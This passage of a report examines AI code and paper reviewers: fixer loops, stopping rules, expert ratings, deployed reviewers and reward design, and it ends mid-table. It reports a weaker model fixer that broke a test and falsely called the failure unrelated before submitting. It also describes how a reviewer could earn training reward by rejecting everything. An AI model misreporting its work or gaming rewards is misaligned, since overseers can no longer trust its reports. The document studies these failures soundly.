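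In one task, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values. The reviewer fairly pointed out that the patch included no new tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model acting as fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed. Sonnet wrote that the failure was unrelated to its changes and submitted the code anyway.

Imbue then ran the reviewer on 15 patches that already passed every test. It raised issues with eight of them, and in six cases the issue was missing test coverage. After the fixers dealt with the comments, one of the 15 patches was worse. On the wider set of tasks, more than 70% of trials showed no change in score, and the change in the mean score was not statistically significant.

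The reviews may have had an effect despite the null result, because repairs and damage can cancel out in a mean and many useful edits don't affect the tests. In one trial, a fixer stopped a program from repeating its setup every time another part requested the version number, and the score stayed the same. The benchmark also adds noise. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken, so a patch that passes may still be wrong, and the score may drop even if the code didn't get worse.

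Sonnet, the weaker fixer, changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full review and 19 when it received a summary, while Opus changed about 10 either way. On one task, Sonnet made four lines of sensible corrections when given the summary. When given the full review of the same patch, it restructured eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8.

Telling the fixer to address an issue only "when confident", rather than simply to fix it, eliminated the worst failures. Imbue found that the exact wording hardly mattered as long as it let the fixer skip issues. Imbue doesn't report how many fewer repairs the fixer made with the softer wording, so the fixer may have avoided some failures by leaving real faults in place.

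In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a critic checked the reviewer's findings before the coding model acted on them. This raised the share of solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a similar collection, from 71.6% to 75.2%, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. On one task, the critic failed to reject the reviewer's question about what would happen if a user called a reading function separately. The coding model then added the function and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed the hidden tests. Without review, the same model had passed them with a smaller patch.

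The critic could also be too agreeable. When Qiu and Gill compared the reviews with human comments on real code changes, their system at first scored below a single reviewer, because the critic endorsed speculative findings and dropped a real one when the reviewer pushed back. They changed the prompts so that the critic had to state whether it was citing contrary code or only raising a doubt, and the reviewer had to answer a doubt with code. The system then scored highest of the methods tested, though a correct finding could still count as wrong if no human had made it.

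### Whether reviewers stop objecting

Many pipelines repeat the cycle until the reviewer approves. Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested part of this process, a second review of unchanged work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In one version of the experiment, it then asked the author questions, received answers and reviewed the work again. On average, the second round raised the number of planted errors found from 2.6 to 3.0 and the number of false findings from 5.2 to 8.5.

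Song attributes the false findings to pressure to report something once the real errors have run out, but the reviewer had found only about half of the planted errors in the first round. Those may have been the only ones it could find. Some of the "false" findings may also have been real faults that nobody planted. A fresh second review, without the questions, produced the most false findings.

Objections usually end when someone revises the work between rounds. *PaperJury* (2026), a system that reviews and edits scientific papers, finished after an average of 3.1 rounds and never reached its limit of five. A comparison system that let a model judge decide when to stop reached the limit on 2 of 12 papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), rejected papers were revised and sent back to model reviewers. All the machine-written papers were accepted within two revisions, but 5% of the human-written ones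 still hadn't been accepted after five. Nobody had established which of those papers deserved acceptance.

*ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, provides a clearer case. Its critic rejected the solution to one problem at every stage, although human referees later judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On another problem, a critic with memory of earlier rounds accepted seven intermediate versions that a critic with a fresh context rejected. The referees judged that solution incomplete, so the critic with the fresh context was right.

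### Rules for stopping

Revising work until the reviewer approves gives defective work repeated chances to be approved. Suppose that the reviewer from the earlier example, which rejects 80% of defective work and 30% of correct work, gives independent verdicts and that the revisions fix nothing. It approves a defective piece 20% of the time in one round, 49% within three rounds and 67% within five. Correct work has a 97% chance of approval within three rounds, provided that the needless revisions don't spoil it. The critic that never accepted a sound proof shows that verdicts in a real loop may be far from independent.

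*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) compared stopping rules. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revised faulty Python functions three times, and the researchers worked out where each rule would have stopped it. The feedback between revisions was about test results, not a reviewer's objections, and some of it was deliberately outdated, false or missing.

| Stop when | Runs that ended in acceptance | Accepted programs that were wrong | Average revisions |
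|---|---|---|---|
| The author model declares the code correct | 99.8% | 29.5% | 1.03 |
| A larger model approves | 79.4% | 4.6% | 1.52 |
| The author approves and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 1.55 |
| A separate set of tests passes | 78.8% | 0% | 1.52 |

The larger model did fairly well as a reviewer, but tests did better. The zero in the last row makes the tests look better than they are, because they come from the same collection as the hidden tests used to judge which programs were correct.

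Without a stopping rule, further revision could undo earlier success. When the feedback accurately reported the failed tests, 82% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67% after two. Simple pass-or-fail feedback produced no drop, so extra rounds aren't always harmful. In a separate test, the prompt allowed the model to return the code unchanged, and the model broke only 5 of 135 correct programs when given accurate reports. The two tests used different starting programs, but the result fits Imbue's finding about letting a fixer skip things.

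Outdated objections can also lead a model to break correct work. Gao and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model correct programs along with test reports from earlier, faulty versions. The model broke 34 of the 135 programs, compared with 4 when the reports described the current code. A pipeline that gives the model a review of the previous draft could presumably cause the same mistake.

Other rules end the revisions when further rounds make little difference. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for telescope proposals, stops when successive drafts are very similar and their scores have stopped changing, partly because its reviewer may repeat nearly the same comments each round. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) waits until the answer has stopped both changing and improving. Either rule can end a pointless exchange over nitpicks, but it can also end the revisions while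 the draft still contains a serious error.

Under the rule in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), the review process can stop only when every high-consequence concern is resolved. It continues if there is something definite to work on in another round, and hands the case over if the missing evidence or expertise has to come from outside. Nitpicks can't prolong the process, but a false objection that sounds serious still can.

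A pipeline can also keep the last version that passed its checks and reject any revision that fails them. Gao and colleagues tried this with the smaller Qwen model. With the safeguard, the model broke none of the 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without it. It also repaired fewer of the 135 faulty programs, 93 instead of 100. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

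## Expert assessments of machine-written paper reviews

The evidence about machine reviews of scientific papers depends on experts in the field who can judge each criticism, because papers have neither the tests that can show whether an objection to a program was right nor the reference answers available for olympiad problems.

Many studies have instead checked whether a model accepts and rejects the same papers as a conference did, which gives little information about the quality of its criticisms. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees and a repeat of it in 2021 both showed that conference decisions are partly luck. A model can also match most decisions without evaluating the papers, since rejecting everything would match 70% of the decisions at a conference that accepts 30% of submissions. And, as with code, a model can reach the right verdict for an irrelevant reason.

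### Ratings of individual criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms, one at a time, of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. The scientists rated papers from their own fields and spent 469 hours in total. *Nature Communications* had published 73 of the papers, and *Nature* and its other sister journals had published the rest. The journals had released the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their original manuscripts, so the models could review the same version as the human reviewers.

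GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote one review per paper. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might host the published paper or its reviews. The models were prompted to give at most five criticisms, all significant and factually correct, and were allowed to submit an empty review if the paper had no significant issues.

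The experts first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated, and were told to mark it incorrect if they had even a slight doubt. They then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for instance) or not significant, meaning the reviewer should have left it out. Criticisms rated not significant are close to what this report calls nitpicks. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, the experts also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Finally, they picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The table shows the percentage of each reviewer's criticisms at each rating, calculated from the published counts.

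| | Incorrect | Not significant | Marginally significant | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 6 | 15 | 29 | 50 |
| Worst human reviewer | 14 | 28 | 25 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 7 | 21 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 7 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 17 | 6 | 23 | 54 |

The first two columns together cover the criticisms that an author would have been better off without. These make up 20% to 23% of the models' criticisms, 21% of the best human reviewer's and 42% of the worst human reviewer's. The models were about level with the best human reviewer, but more of their unhelpful criticisms were incorrect and fewer were trivial.

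Kim and colleagues also calculated the share of each reviewer's criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, giving each paper equal weight. The share was 60% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for the best human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 53% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 50%, neither clearly different from the best human.

The comparison probably favours the models. The models listed only their five most important points, while the human reviewers listed as many as they liked, about nine on average and 72 in one case. Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for the models and say that averaging by paper removes the difference. But a person who lists three serious criticisms and six typos scores 33%, while a model that lists only the three criticisms scores 100%. The models' prompt also stressed the three qualities that the experts rated. When the experts compared whole reviews,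 they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review in 49% of cases, and the other two models' in about 30%. The form identified which reviews were machine-written, so the experts' opinions of AI could have affected their ratings in either direction.

Every machine review in the published statistics has at least two criticisms, although the prompt allowed reviews with none. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each leave out one paper, so each model may have written one review without criticisms. The papers were first submissions and may well have had two real faults each, though the pattern could also reflect a reluctance to give a clean verdict. The reviewers were also asked for at least five literature citations, which made an empty review awkward because it would have nothing to cite.

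### The experts' complaints

The experts could add comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the machine reviews into 16 categories. The five largest categories contain almost three quarters of these comments.

| Weakness of the machine review | Comments |
|---|---|
| Treats normal practice in the field as a fault | 54 |
| Makes demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
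| Claims that something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats the other machine reviews | 28 |
| Is vague or verbose, or gives the authors nothing definite to do | 24 |

The two largest categories are about misjudged importance. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were absent but called the comment "irrelevant" for this paper, because CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. The objection resembles what Jin and Chen call an added requirement, except that other fields do have this requirement. Unlike a software team, which can write its norms into a guidelines file, a scientific field often leaves its norms unwritten.

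The third category is factual error. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The expert replied, "The paper explicitly addresses this issue," and cited the equation and the lines that explain it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the agents summarise earlier material when they have read too much to keep in full. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.0 Pro was correct no more often than Claude Opus 4.5, even though it could take in about five times as much text.

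The many complaints about importance seem to conflict with the ratings, in which the experts called only 6% to 7% of machine criticisms not significant. Part of the explanation is that the experts rated some overstated criticisms as incorrect. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect criticisms to ignorance of a field's conventions, lost material and the inflation of minor issues, so the "incorrect" category includes exaggerated true claims as well as false ones. The comments were also optional, so the counts show which faults experts thought worth mentioning and may not reflect how often each fault occurred.

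Some of the verbosity came from the prompt, which required a concise review but also five to seven sentences of comment on every passage the reviewer quoted.

When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. A second model that raises the same objection may therefore add little independent support.

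The experts also praised the machine reviews, most often for checking statistics (45 comments) and reading the authors' code (28). In one case, GPT-5.2 used the code to show that a paper described its central formula inconsistently, which no other reviewer had checked.

### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but they would often agree by chance because they marked most criticisms as correct. The published figures imply that 165 criticisms were marked incorrect by at least one scientist, but only 36 by both.

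The same arithmetic can be done separately for machine and human criticisms.

| | Criticisms rated twice | Incorrect according to at least one expert | Incorrect according to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reviewers | 340 | 67 (20%) | 25 (7%) |
| Human reviewers | 568 | 98 (17%) | 11 (2%) |

If one expert's doubt is enough to count a criticism as a mistake, machines and people made mistakes at similar rates. If two experts must doubt it, the machines made about four times as many, which suggests that their mistakes were more clear-cut. That difference is based on few criticisms, so its size is uncertain. The experts agreed only 60% of the time when rating significance on three levels, so the line between a nitpick and a useful remark is even less certain.

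Reviews written by people also contain many errors. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions in its sample of reviews were misinformed, meaning that the weakness depended on a false premise or the paper already answered the question. Kim and colleagues describe the data as 657 points about 40 papers from ICLR 2021 to 2023, annotated by 15 graduate students in AI. Reviewers finished with ICLR 2023 submissions before ChatGPT was released, so people presumably wrote these reviews.

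By that standard, the 13% to 17% of machine criticisms that the experts marked incorrect is not unusual, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The students were not specialists in each paper's subfield, and they looked for factual errors, while the scientists could also reject a criticism for being unclear.

Expert ratings can't establish a false rejection rate, because that requires papers known to be sound, and nobody can certify that a paper has no flaws, even one published in a *Nature* journal. The models read the first submissions, which the authors later revised, so some of the criticisms may have been right about the first version but wrong about the published one. The experts also rated only criticisms that reviewers had made, so the results omit any flaw that every reviewer missed.

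Models do not yet seem able to replace experts in judging reviews. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model judges whether each criticism is correct, significant and well supported, the same three criteria the experts used. The model found that 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three, compared with 60% in the expert study. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 75% and 53%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers 78 papers and a later version of the reviewing software, but the gap is large. In a separate check, three candidate judges had agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The experts reached that level of agreement while disagreeing about which criticisms were wrong, so a model judge can too.

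### Reviews of accepted and rejected papers

Comparing a model's reviews of two groups of papers that differ in average quality can help reveal routine criticism, without establishing the quality of any single paper. If the model responds to what the papers contain, its reviews of the two groups should differ. If they don't, the criticism probably comes from the model's habits, even when each point is defensible in isolation. Almost any paper could use a larger sample or one more comparison, so a model can make those requests of every paper and rarely be wrong. Kim and colleagues couldn't compare reviews this way because every paper in their study was eventually published.

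Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared reviews written by people with reviews from five specialised systems that other researchers published in 2024 and 2025. The reviews covered 404 accepted and 196 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite split each review into separate points and judged them. The researchers used these judgements to score the reviews for depth, how well earlier literature supported claims about novelty, the share of critical and minor flaws found, whether serious flaws came first, and constructiveness.

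The human reviews of accepted and rejected papers differed on four of these scores. Among the flaw scores, the largest difference was for critical flaws. Human reviewers found a share of the known critical flaws that was about five percentage points higher in rejected papers than in accepted ones. Across the five machine systems, only one score differed significantly. DeepReview put serious flaws slightly nearer the top in its reviews of accepted papers, by 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues conclude that the machine systems apply "an essentially uniform standard" whatever the merit of the paper.

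This result is consistent with criticism by routine, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The flaw scores measure the share of known flaws found, so a system that found a fifth of the flaws in every paper would score the same on good and bad papers, even though it would raise more objections to the bad ones. The machine scores for critical flaws also varied about twice as much from paper to paper as the human scores did, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of five points. The human reviews also had an advantage, because conferences use them to decide which papers to accept. Finally, the five systems are older than the models in the expert study, and those newer models might respond more to quality.

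*PRISM* also shows that a system's focus on trivia depends on its design. TreeReview, which works through a branching list of questions, devoted about 26% of its effort to clarity and formatting, the equivalent of nitpicks in code review. The other four systems stayed close to the human level, at roughly 7% to 14%.

The study's most comforting result is that no system invented a critical flaw, only minor ones. This may be a product of the method, because the study appears to classify flaws as critical or minor only after confirming that they are real. The false claim about the air pollution study would have been a serious problem if true.

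### Generous scores with routine objections

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) found in *PRAIB* that some models always find something wrong with a paper but still give high scores. They had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, using several prompts, and compared the results with the human reviews. The table shows results for the most detailed prompt. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and the last two columns cover only papers from 2025.

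| | Ratings of 7 or more | Average length in words | Weaknesses per review | Human-noted weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 22% | 532 | 5.6 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 637 | 4.3 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 1,120 | 6.9 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 898 | 7.1 | 77% |
| OpenReviewer | 24% | 678 | 6.3 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 1,449 | 10.2 | 93% |

Żurawicki and colleagues summarise the machine reviews as longer than human ones, biased towards high ratings, and often missing weaknesses that people noted. All three points are true of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, but GPT-5 and OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, gave ratings much like those of human reviewers. GPT-5 also covered nearly all the weaknesses that people noted, but it listed almost twice as many as they did, so roughly half of its list was not in the human reviews.

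Those extra weaknesses may be valid. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about a quarter of the machine criticisms had no human counterpart, and experts judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the rest. The unmatched criticisms were a little less likely to be highly significant. Matching a human review is therefore a poor test of whether a criticism is right. Some of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised and the models "missed" may also have been mistakes, given the error rates in *ReviewScore*.

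A model can list many faults in a paper and still rate it highly because review forms have separate sections for weaknesses and ratings. It may fill in the weaknesses section because the form has one, then choose a rating that barely depends on what it wrote. It would then need much less evidence to report a fault than to give a low rating. GPT-5-mini, which overrated weaker papers even under the tough-reviewer prompt described earlier, may have done this.

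DeepSeek is the clearest case. With the shorter of the two prompts, it rated 93% of the papers an 8. With the longer one, its ratings varied more, but it listed about four weaknesses per paper with a standard deviation of only 1.1, compared with 4.4 for human reviewers. Some of the human variation comes from different people's habits, which a single model doesn't have, but DeepSeek's count still varied so little that it was close to a quota.

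Ratings from most of the models also depended heavily on the prompt. Żurawicki and colleagues measured whether each model ranked papers similarly under both prompts, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.76 on ICLR papers and 0.47 on NeurIPS papers. The other four scored near or below zero, which suggests that the wording of the prompt influenced their ratings more than the paper did.

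Such a reviewer seems lenient if people use its ratings and harsh if they use the weaknesses it lists. An editor who accepted every paper that DeepSeek rated 7 or higher under the shorter prompt would accept nearly all of them, while one who required a review with no weaknesses would accept almost none. Neither rule would help an editor much in identifying good papers.

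## Records from deployed code reviewers

Companies that run reviewers on live code can count the reviewers' comments and how often developers act on them. They rarely know how many comments are right, because nobody determines the correct verdict on each change. But these records cover far more work than any benchmark, and they show what happens when developers are free to ignore the reviewer.

### OpenAI's figures for Codex

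Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the Codex reviewer checked every pull request (a developer's request to merge a change into a project's code) inside OpenAI. By October of that year, it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Over 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive. OpenAI reported these figures itself and doesn't say how many comments or reactions they are based on.

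Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on Codex-written and human-written code. The seven-point gap might mean that more of its comments on Codex's code are wrong or trivial, or that people are less willing to rework code they didn't write. In a separate test on OpenAI's codebase, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the known issues in Codex's code than in human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may overlook some of its own mistakes, but the test can't confirm that.

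OpenAI also had people judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, with a default prompt and only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. That fits the company's stated choice of precision over detection. GPT-5 had already caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code, so training wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

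Trębacz and colleagues report that giving the reviewer more computation mostly reduced false alarms further. However, the test they describe contained only issues that people had already identified, and they acknowledge that it can't show whether a new finding is correct.

### How often reviewers report nothing

The share of reviews without findings helps show whether a reviewer objects by habit, since one that did would almost always find something to criticize. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its Copilot reviewer makes no comment in 29% of reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from the company's internal use of its reviewer. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a Microsoft employee independently counted the findings of Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel patches.

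| Reviewer | Changes reviewed | Share with no findings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Pull requests written entirely by Codex | 64% |
| Copilot | All reviews | 29% |
| Claude Code Review | Pull requests of under 50 lines | 69% |
| Claude Code Review | Pull requests of over 1,000 lines | 16% |
| Sashiko | 406 sets of memory-management patches | at most 38% |

The Sashiko figure is a maximum because some of the reviews without findings may simply have failed to run.

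None of these reviewers objects to everything. The differences between them are weak evidence of which is fussier, because they reviewed different code, and the two Claude rows show how much the frequency of objections depends on the size of the change. Larger changes contain more bugs, but they also give a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm, as in the ten-check example above. A reviewer that raises no objection isn't necessarily right to approve, since reviewers also miss bugs, as with the Django patches.

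GitHub says that 71% of Copilot's reviews contain "actionable feedback" and that the other 29% contain no comments. It must therefore be using a generous definition of "actionable" that covers every review with a comment.

When Copilot leaves no comments on a review, that is partly by design. GitHub aimed for thoroughness when it started building the reviewer in 2024, but it came to believe that developers preferred fewer, more useful comments. Although a later model made reviews 16% slower, GitHub adopted it because it raised the rate of positive feedback by 6%. Copilot still averages about 5.1 comments per review.

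### Objecting without blocking

Products can also limit the harm from needless objections by not letting them delay a merge. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the Claude reviewer, describes three labels for findings. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue that shouldn't block the change, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that the change didn't introduce. For the delivery change, the unnamed constant would be a Nit and the missing currency check would be Pre-existing. A false claim that orders of exactly £50 still pay for delivery would presumably be labelled Important, since the reviewer that made the error also assigns the label.

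The review always ends with a neutral result on GitHub, which never blocks a merge, however severe the findings are labeled. A team that wants findings to block merges can have its own software read the number of findings at each severity. If that software blocks on any Important finding, every false claim of a serious bug again becomes a false rejection.

A crashed review ends with the same neutral result as one that finds no problems, so a developer has to read the title to tell them apart. When a review finds nothing, the title shows this, and Claude may also post a short confirmation.

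By default, the reviewer looks for bugs that would break a working product and ignores formatting and missing tests. Teams can change this in a file called `REVIEW.md`, whose contents go to every agent involved in the review as its highest-priority instructions. Anthropic suggests several uses for it:

- The team can define "Important" for its own project. A backend service might reserve the label for incorrect logic, leaked personal data and changes that would prevent a rollback.
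- It can cap the Nits, for instance at five per review, with a count of the rest in the summary.
- It can require evidence, such as a file and line number for any claim about how the code behaves.
- It can suppress new Nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through round after round over style.

The definition of "Important" is an approval criterion, while the cap only limits how many Nits the developer has to read. The cap can hide a serious bug if the reviewer mislabels it as a Nit. Of the four instructions, only the evidence rule is aimed at false claims. It resembles Jin and Chen's proposal that a reviewer should have to back up each rejection. Anthropic says the rule reduces false positives but gives no figures.

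Letting a reviewer object without blocking a change doesn't prevent false approvals. In its training material, Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the approvals a change needs. It therefore advises teams to require approval from a designated code owner and to make sure that all code owners are people.

### The dispute over Sashiko

Linux kernel developers send patches to public mailing lists, where the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide what to accept. Sashiko, an automated reviewer that uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads these patches and can email its findings if the relevant maintainers have asked for them. Roman Gushchin leads the project. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that Sashiko produced over 10,000 reviews within its first month, averaging about 3,500 words per patch, including quoted code.

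In May 2026, a maintainer protested angrily to the list about Sashiko's approvals (Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*). Sashiko had started adding a "Reviewed-by" tag to patches in which it found no problems. Kernel developers use that tag to declare, in their own name, that a patch has no serious remaining issues, and Kozlowski argued that a tool can't make such a declaration.

Gushchin replied that he only wanted maintainers to know when a review had finished without findings, without having to look it up on a website. He paused the tags and agreed to report clean results in ordinary text instead. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the kernel's policy on the tag, said he had been thinking of human reviewers.

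Another maintainer, Jani Nikula, found Sashiko's objections easier to deal with than its approvals, because a maintainer can check an objection but can't tell how rigorous a review was when it ends with "LGTM" (looks good to me). Kozlowski cited a one-line patch that Sashiko had tagged as reviewed but the maintainer still didn't consider good enough.

Kozlowski also complained about false objections, which by his impression made up roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's output. Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, had the opposite impression. He answered that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true, and that he trusted Sashiko more than human reviewers.

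Both men could be roughly right, because they receive reviews of different code, and the same reviewer's precision is lower where fewer changes are defective. Sashiko may also be better at reviewing some kinds of code than others. Danilo Krummrich, who likes the tool, thought it raised more false alarms and missed more bugs in Rust than in C, though he warned that the kinds of changes he handles may have biased his impression.

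They may also have meant different things by "false". Theodore Tso reported that the ext4 file system's developers thought Sashiko's reviews were good, but that some findings were about older problems unrelated to the patch or things the developers didn't care about. His example was a possible timing error in code that guesses which data a program will read next, where a wrong guess hardly matters. Maintainers might disagree about whether to call that finding true or noise. The ext4 developers decided the false alarms were tolerable and asked for the reviews to go to their whole mailing list.

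Nobody in the thread gave a measured false-positive rate. ThreatCluster's *Sashiko AI Tool Enhances Linux Kernel Code Review Process* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the launch, gives an estimate of around 20%. It also reports that Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 known bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. The detection figure comes from a test, but the summary gives no source for the 20%.

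In an earlier argument over whether to make Sashiko a mandatory part of memory-management work, Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this counted reviews, not comments, and that the error rate for individual comments would be higher. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* reports 466 findings in the 204 reviews with full text. If 60% of those reviews included a real bug, the share of correct findings could be as low as 26%, if each successful review had only one correct finding, or as high as 82%, if the only wrong findings were one in each of the other reviews.

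The same analysis used text patterns to sort the findings by subject. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that were already there. Findings about existing bugs appeared in only 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average and over 75% in a few cases. The analysis didn't check whether the findings were correct.

It also found almost no repetition. Across 16 parts of the kernel, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as duplicates, and both came from similar patches by the same author. This is some evidence that Sashiko isn't repeating stock complaints in every review, though comparing wording could miss complaints repeated in different words.

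Another complaint, from Mauro Carvalho Chehab, was the volume of feedback. He had received nine replies to a series of 13 patches, with some real issues, some false positives and a lot of text explaining his own changes to him. He wanted one short email per series. But he also said that a reviewer with only 20–30% accuracy would be worth having if it was good at catching security holes. This is consistent with the expected-value formula when a missed bug does a lot of harm.

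### What acceptance rates measure

Most operators judge their reviewers by acceptance, the share of comments that developers act on. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, explain how this share was calculated for the reviewer at OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents. The reviewer had published over 1,000 reviews in six months on one of the company's own projects. A language model listed every suggestion on each pull request and judged whether the merged code reflected it. Wang and Smith define the reviewer's precision as the share of its suggestions that made it into the code, and report that it is approaching that of human reviewers.

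A pull request with no suggestions counts as perfect precision, since some changes need only approval. This gives the reviewer credit for correctly approving a change, but it gives the same credit when the reviewer has missed a bug. If a reviewer made no suggestions on half the pull requests and developers used half its suggestions on each of the rest, its precision would average 75%, while a reviewer that never commented would score 100%.

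Their "recall" also differs from the detection rate. It is the reviewer's share of all the suggestions developers adopted, including those from people, so a bug that everyone missed doesn't lower it. The reviewer nearly always comments first, so it gets credit for the obvious suggestions.

Acceptance can be well above or below the share of comments that are right. Let *P* be the share of comments that are right, *u* the share of right comments that developers act on, and *w* the share of wrong comments that they act on. The acceptance rate *R* is then *Pu* + (1 − *P*)*w*, and solving for *P* gives

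$$P = \frac{R - w}{u - w}$$

OpenAI's 53% acceptance rate for comments on human-written code is therefore consistent with very different levels of accuracy. If programmers responded as Gemini did to its own reviews in Tanveer's experiment, acting on 78% of right objections and 17% of wrong ones, about 59% of the comments would be right. If they responded like the more compliant group in the experiment by Yang and colleagues (94% and 29%), the share would be 37%. If they ignored every wrong comment but acted on only 60% of the right ones, it would be 88%. Models solving mathematics problems are a poor guide to how programmers behave, so none of these figures is an estimate of the Codex reviewer's precision.

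Acceptance also favours trivial comments. A developer can act on a comment about naming the constant in the delivery change in a few seconds, and the comment counts as a success. A comment that the shop needs currency checks is more valuable, but it may count as a failure if the developer agrees and files a new request for them. GitHub's *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API* (2026) announces a partial remedy that lets companies compare how many suggestions were posted and applied for each type of comment. But Copilot assigns the types itself, so a nitpick that it labels as something more serious would still distort the comparison.

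The acceptance rate is an even weaker measure when a model acts on the comments. OpenHands offers a command that makes its coding agent fix whatever the reviewer flags and repeat until every check passes. Nearly every comment would then be accepted, so the rate would mainly show how consistently the agent follows the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues mention that Codex often helped code authors make the changes counted in OpenAI's figures.

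Reactions have a different problem, which is that most developers may not leave any. Engineers at Anthropic marked less than 1% of the Claude reviewer's findings as incorrect, but Anthropic doesn't say how many findings they rated. If they rated one in 20, a figure just under 1% could mean that they marked nearly a fifth of the rated findings as incorrect. Developers who consider a reviewer useless may also stop reading its comments, as Kozlowski did, and then they don't rate anything.

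When a model reviewer correctly finds no problems in a change, developers usually have no comment to react to or accept. At the time of the review, that verdict also looks the same as one that missed a bug. Later bug fixes can reveal some of the misses, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests have needed such fixes. They give no figure, and better code-writing models could have contributed to the drop. To estimate how often the reviewer misses bugs and how often it wrongly flags code, an operator could have engineers examine a random sample of changes, including ones the reviewer didn't comment on, without seeing its verdicts.

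## Training that rewards the correct verdict

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike most of the measures described so far. The model reviews work whose correctness is already known, and a program computes a numerical reward by comparing the verdict with the known answer. Training then makes reviews like those that received high rewards more likely.

Suppose the model writes eight reviews of the delivery change `total >= 50`, which is correct. The reviews vary because the model writes with some randomness, and five approve while three reject. If a right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the average reward is 0.25. A common method compares each review's reward with that average, so it makes the five approvals more likely and the three rejections less likely. If all eight reviews had given the same verdict, their rewards would all equal the average, and the model would learn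 nothing from the comparison.

### The mix of examples

A model can also earn rewards without reading the work. If a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1, a reviewer that always rejects averages +0.6 when 80% of the training examples are defective. When half are defective, it averages 0, the same as tossing a coin.

Even if the model doesn't collapse into a single verdict, a lopsided mix moves its threshold. Under this reward it pays to reject whenever a defect is more likely than not, which depends on how common defects are. With *b* as the share of defective examples, the signal-detection model gives the threshold that earns the most:

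$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-b}{b}$$

The table applies this to the reviewer from the earlier example, whose *d'* was 1.37.

| Defective share of training examples | Best *c* | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Average reward |
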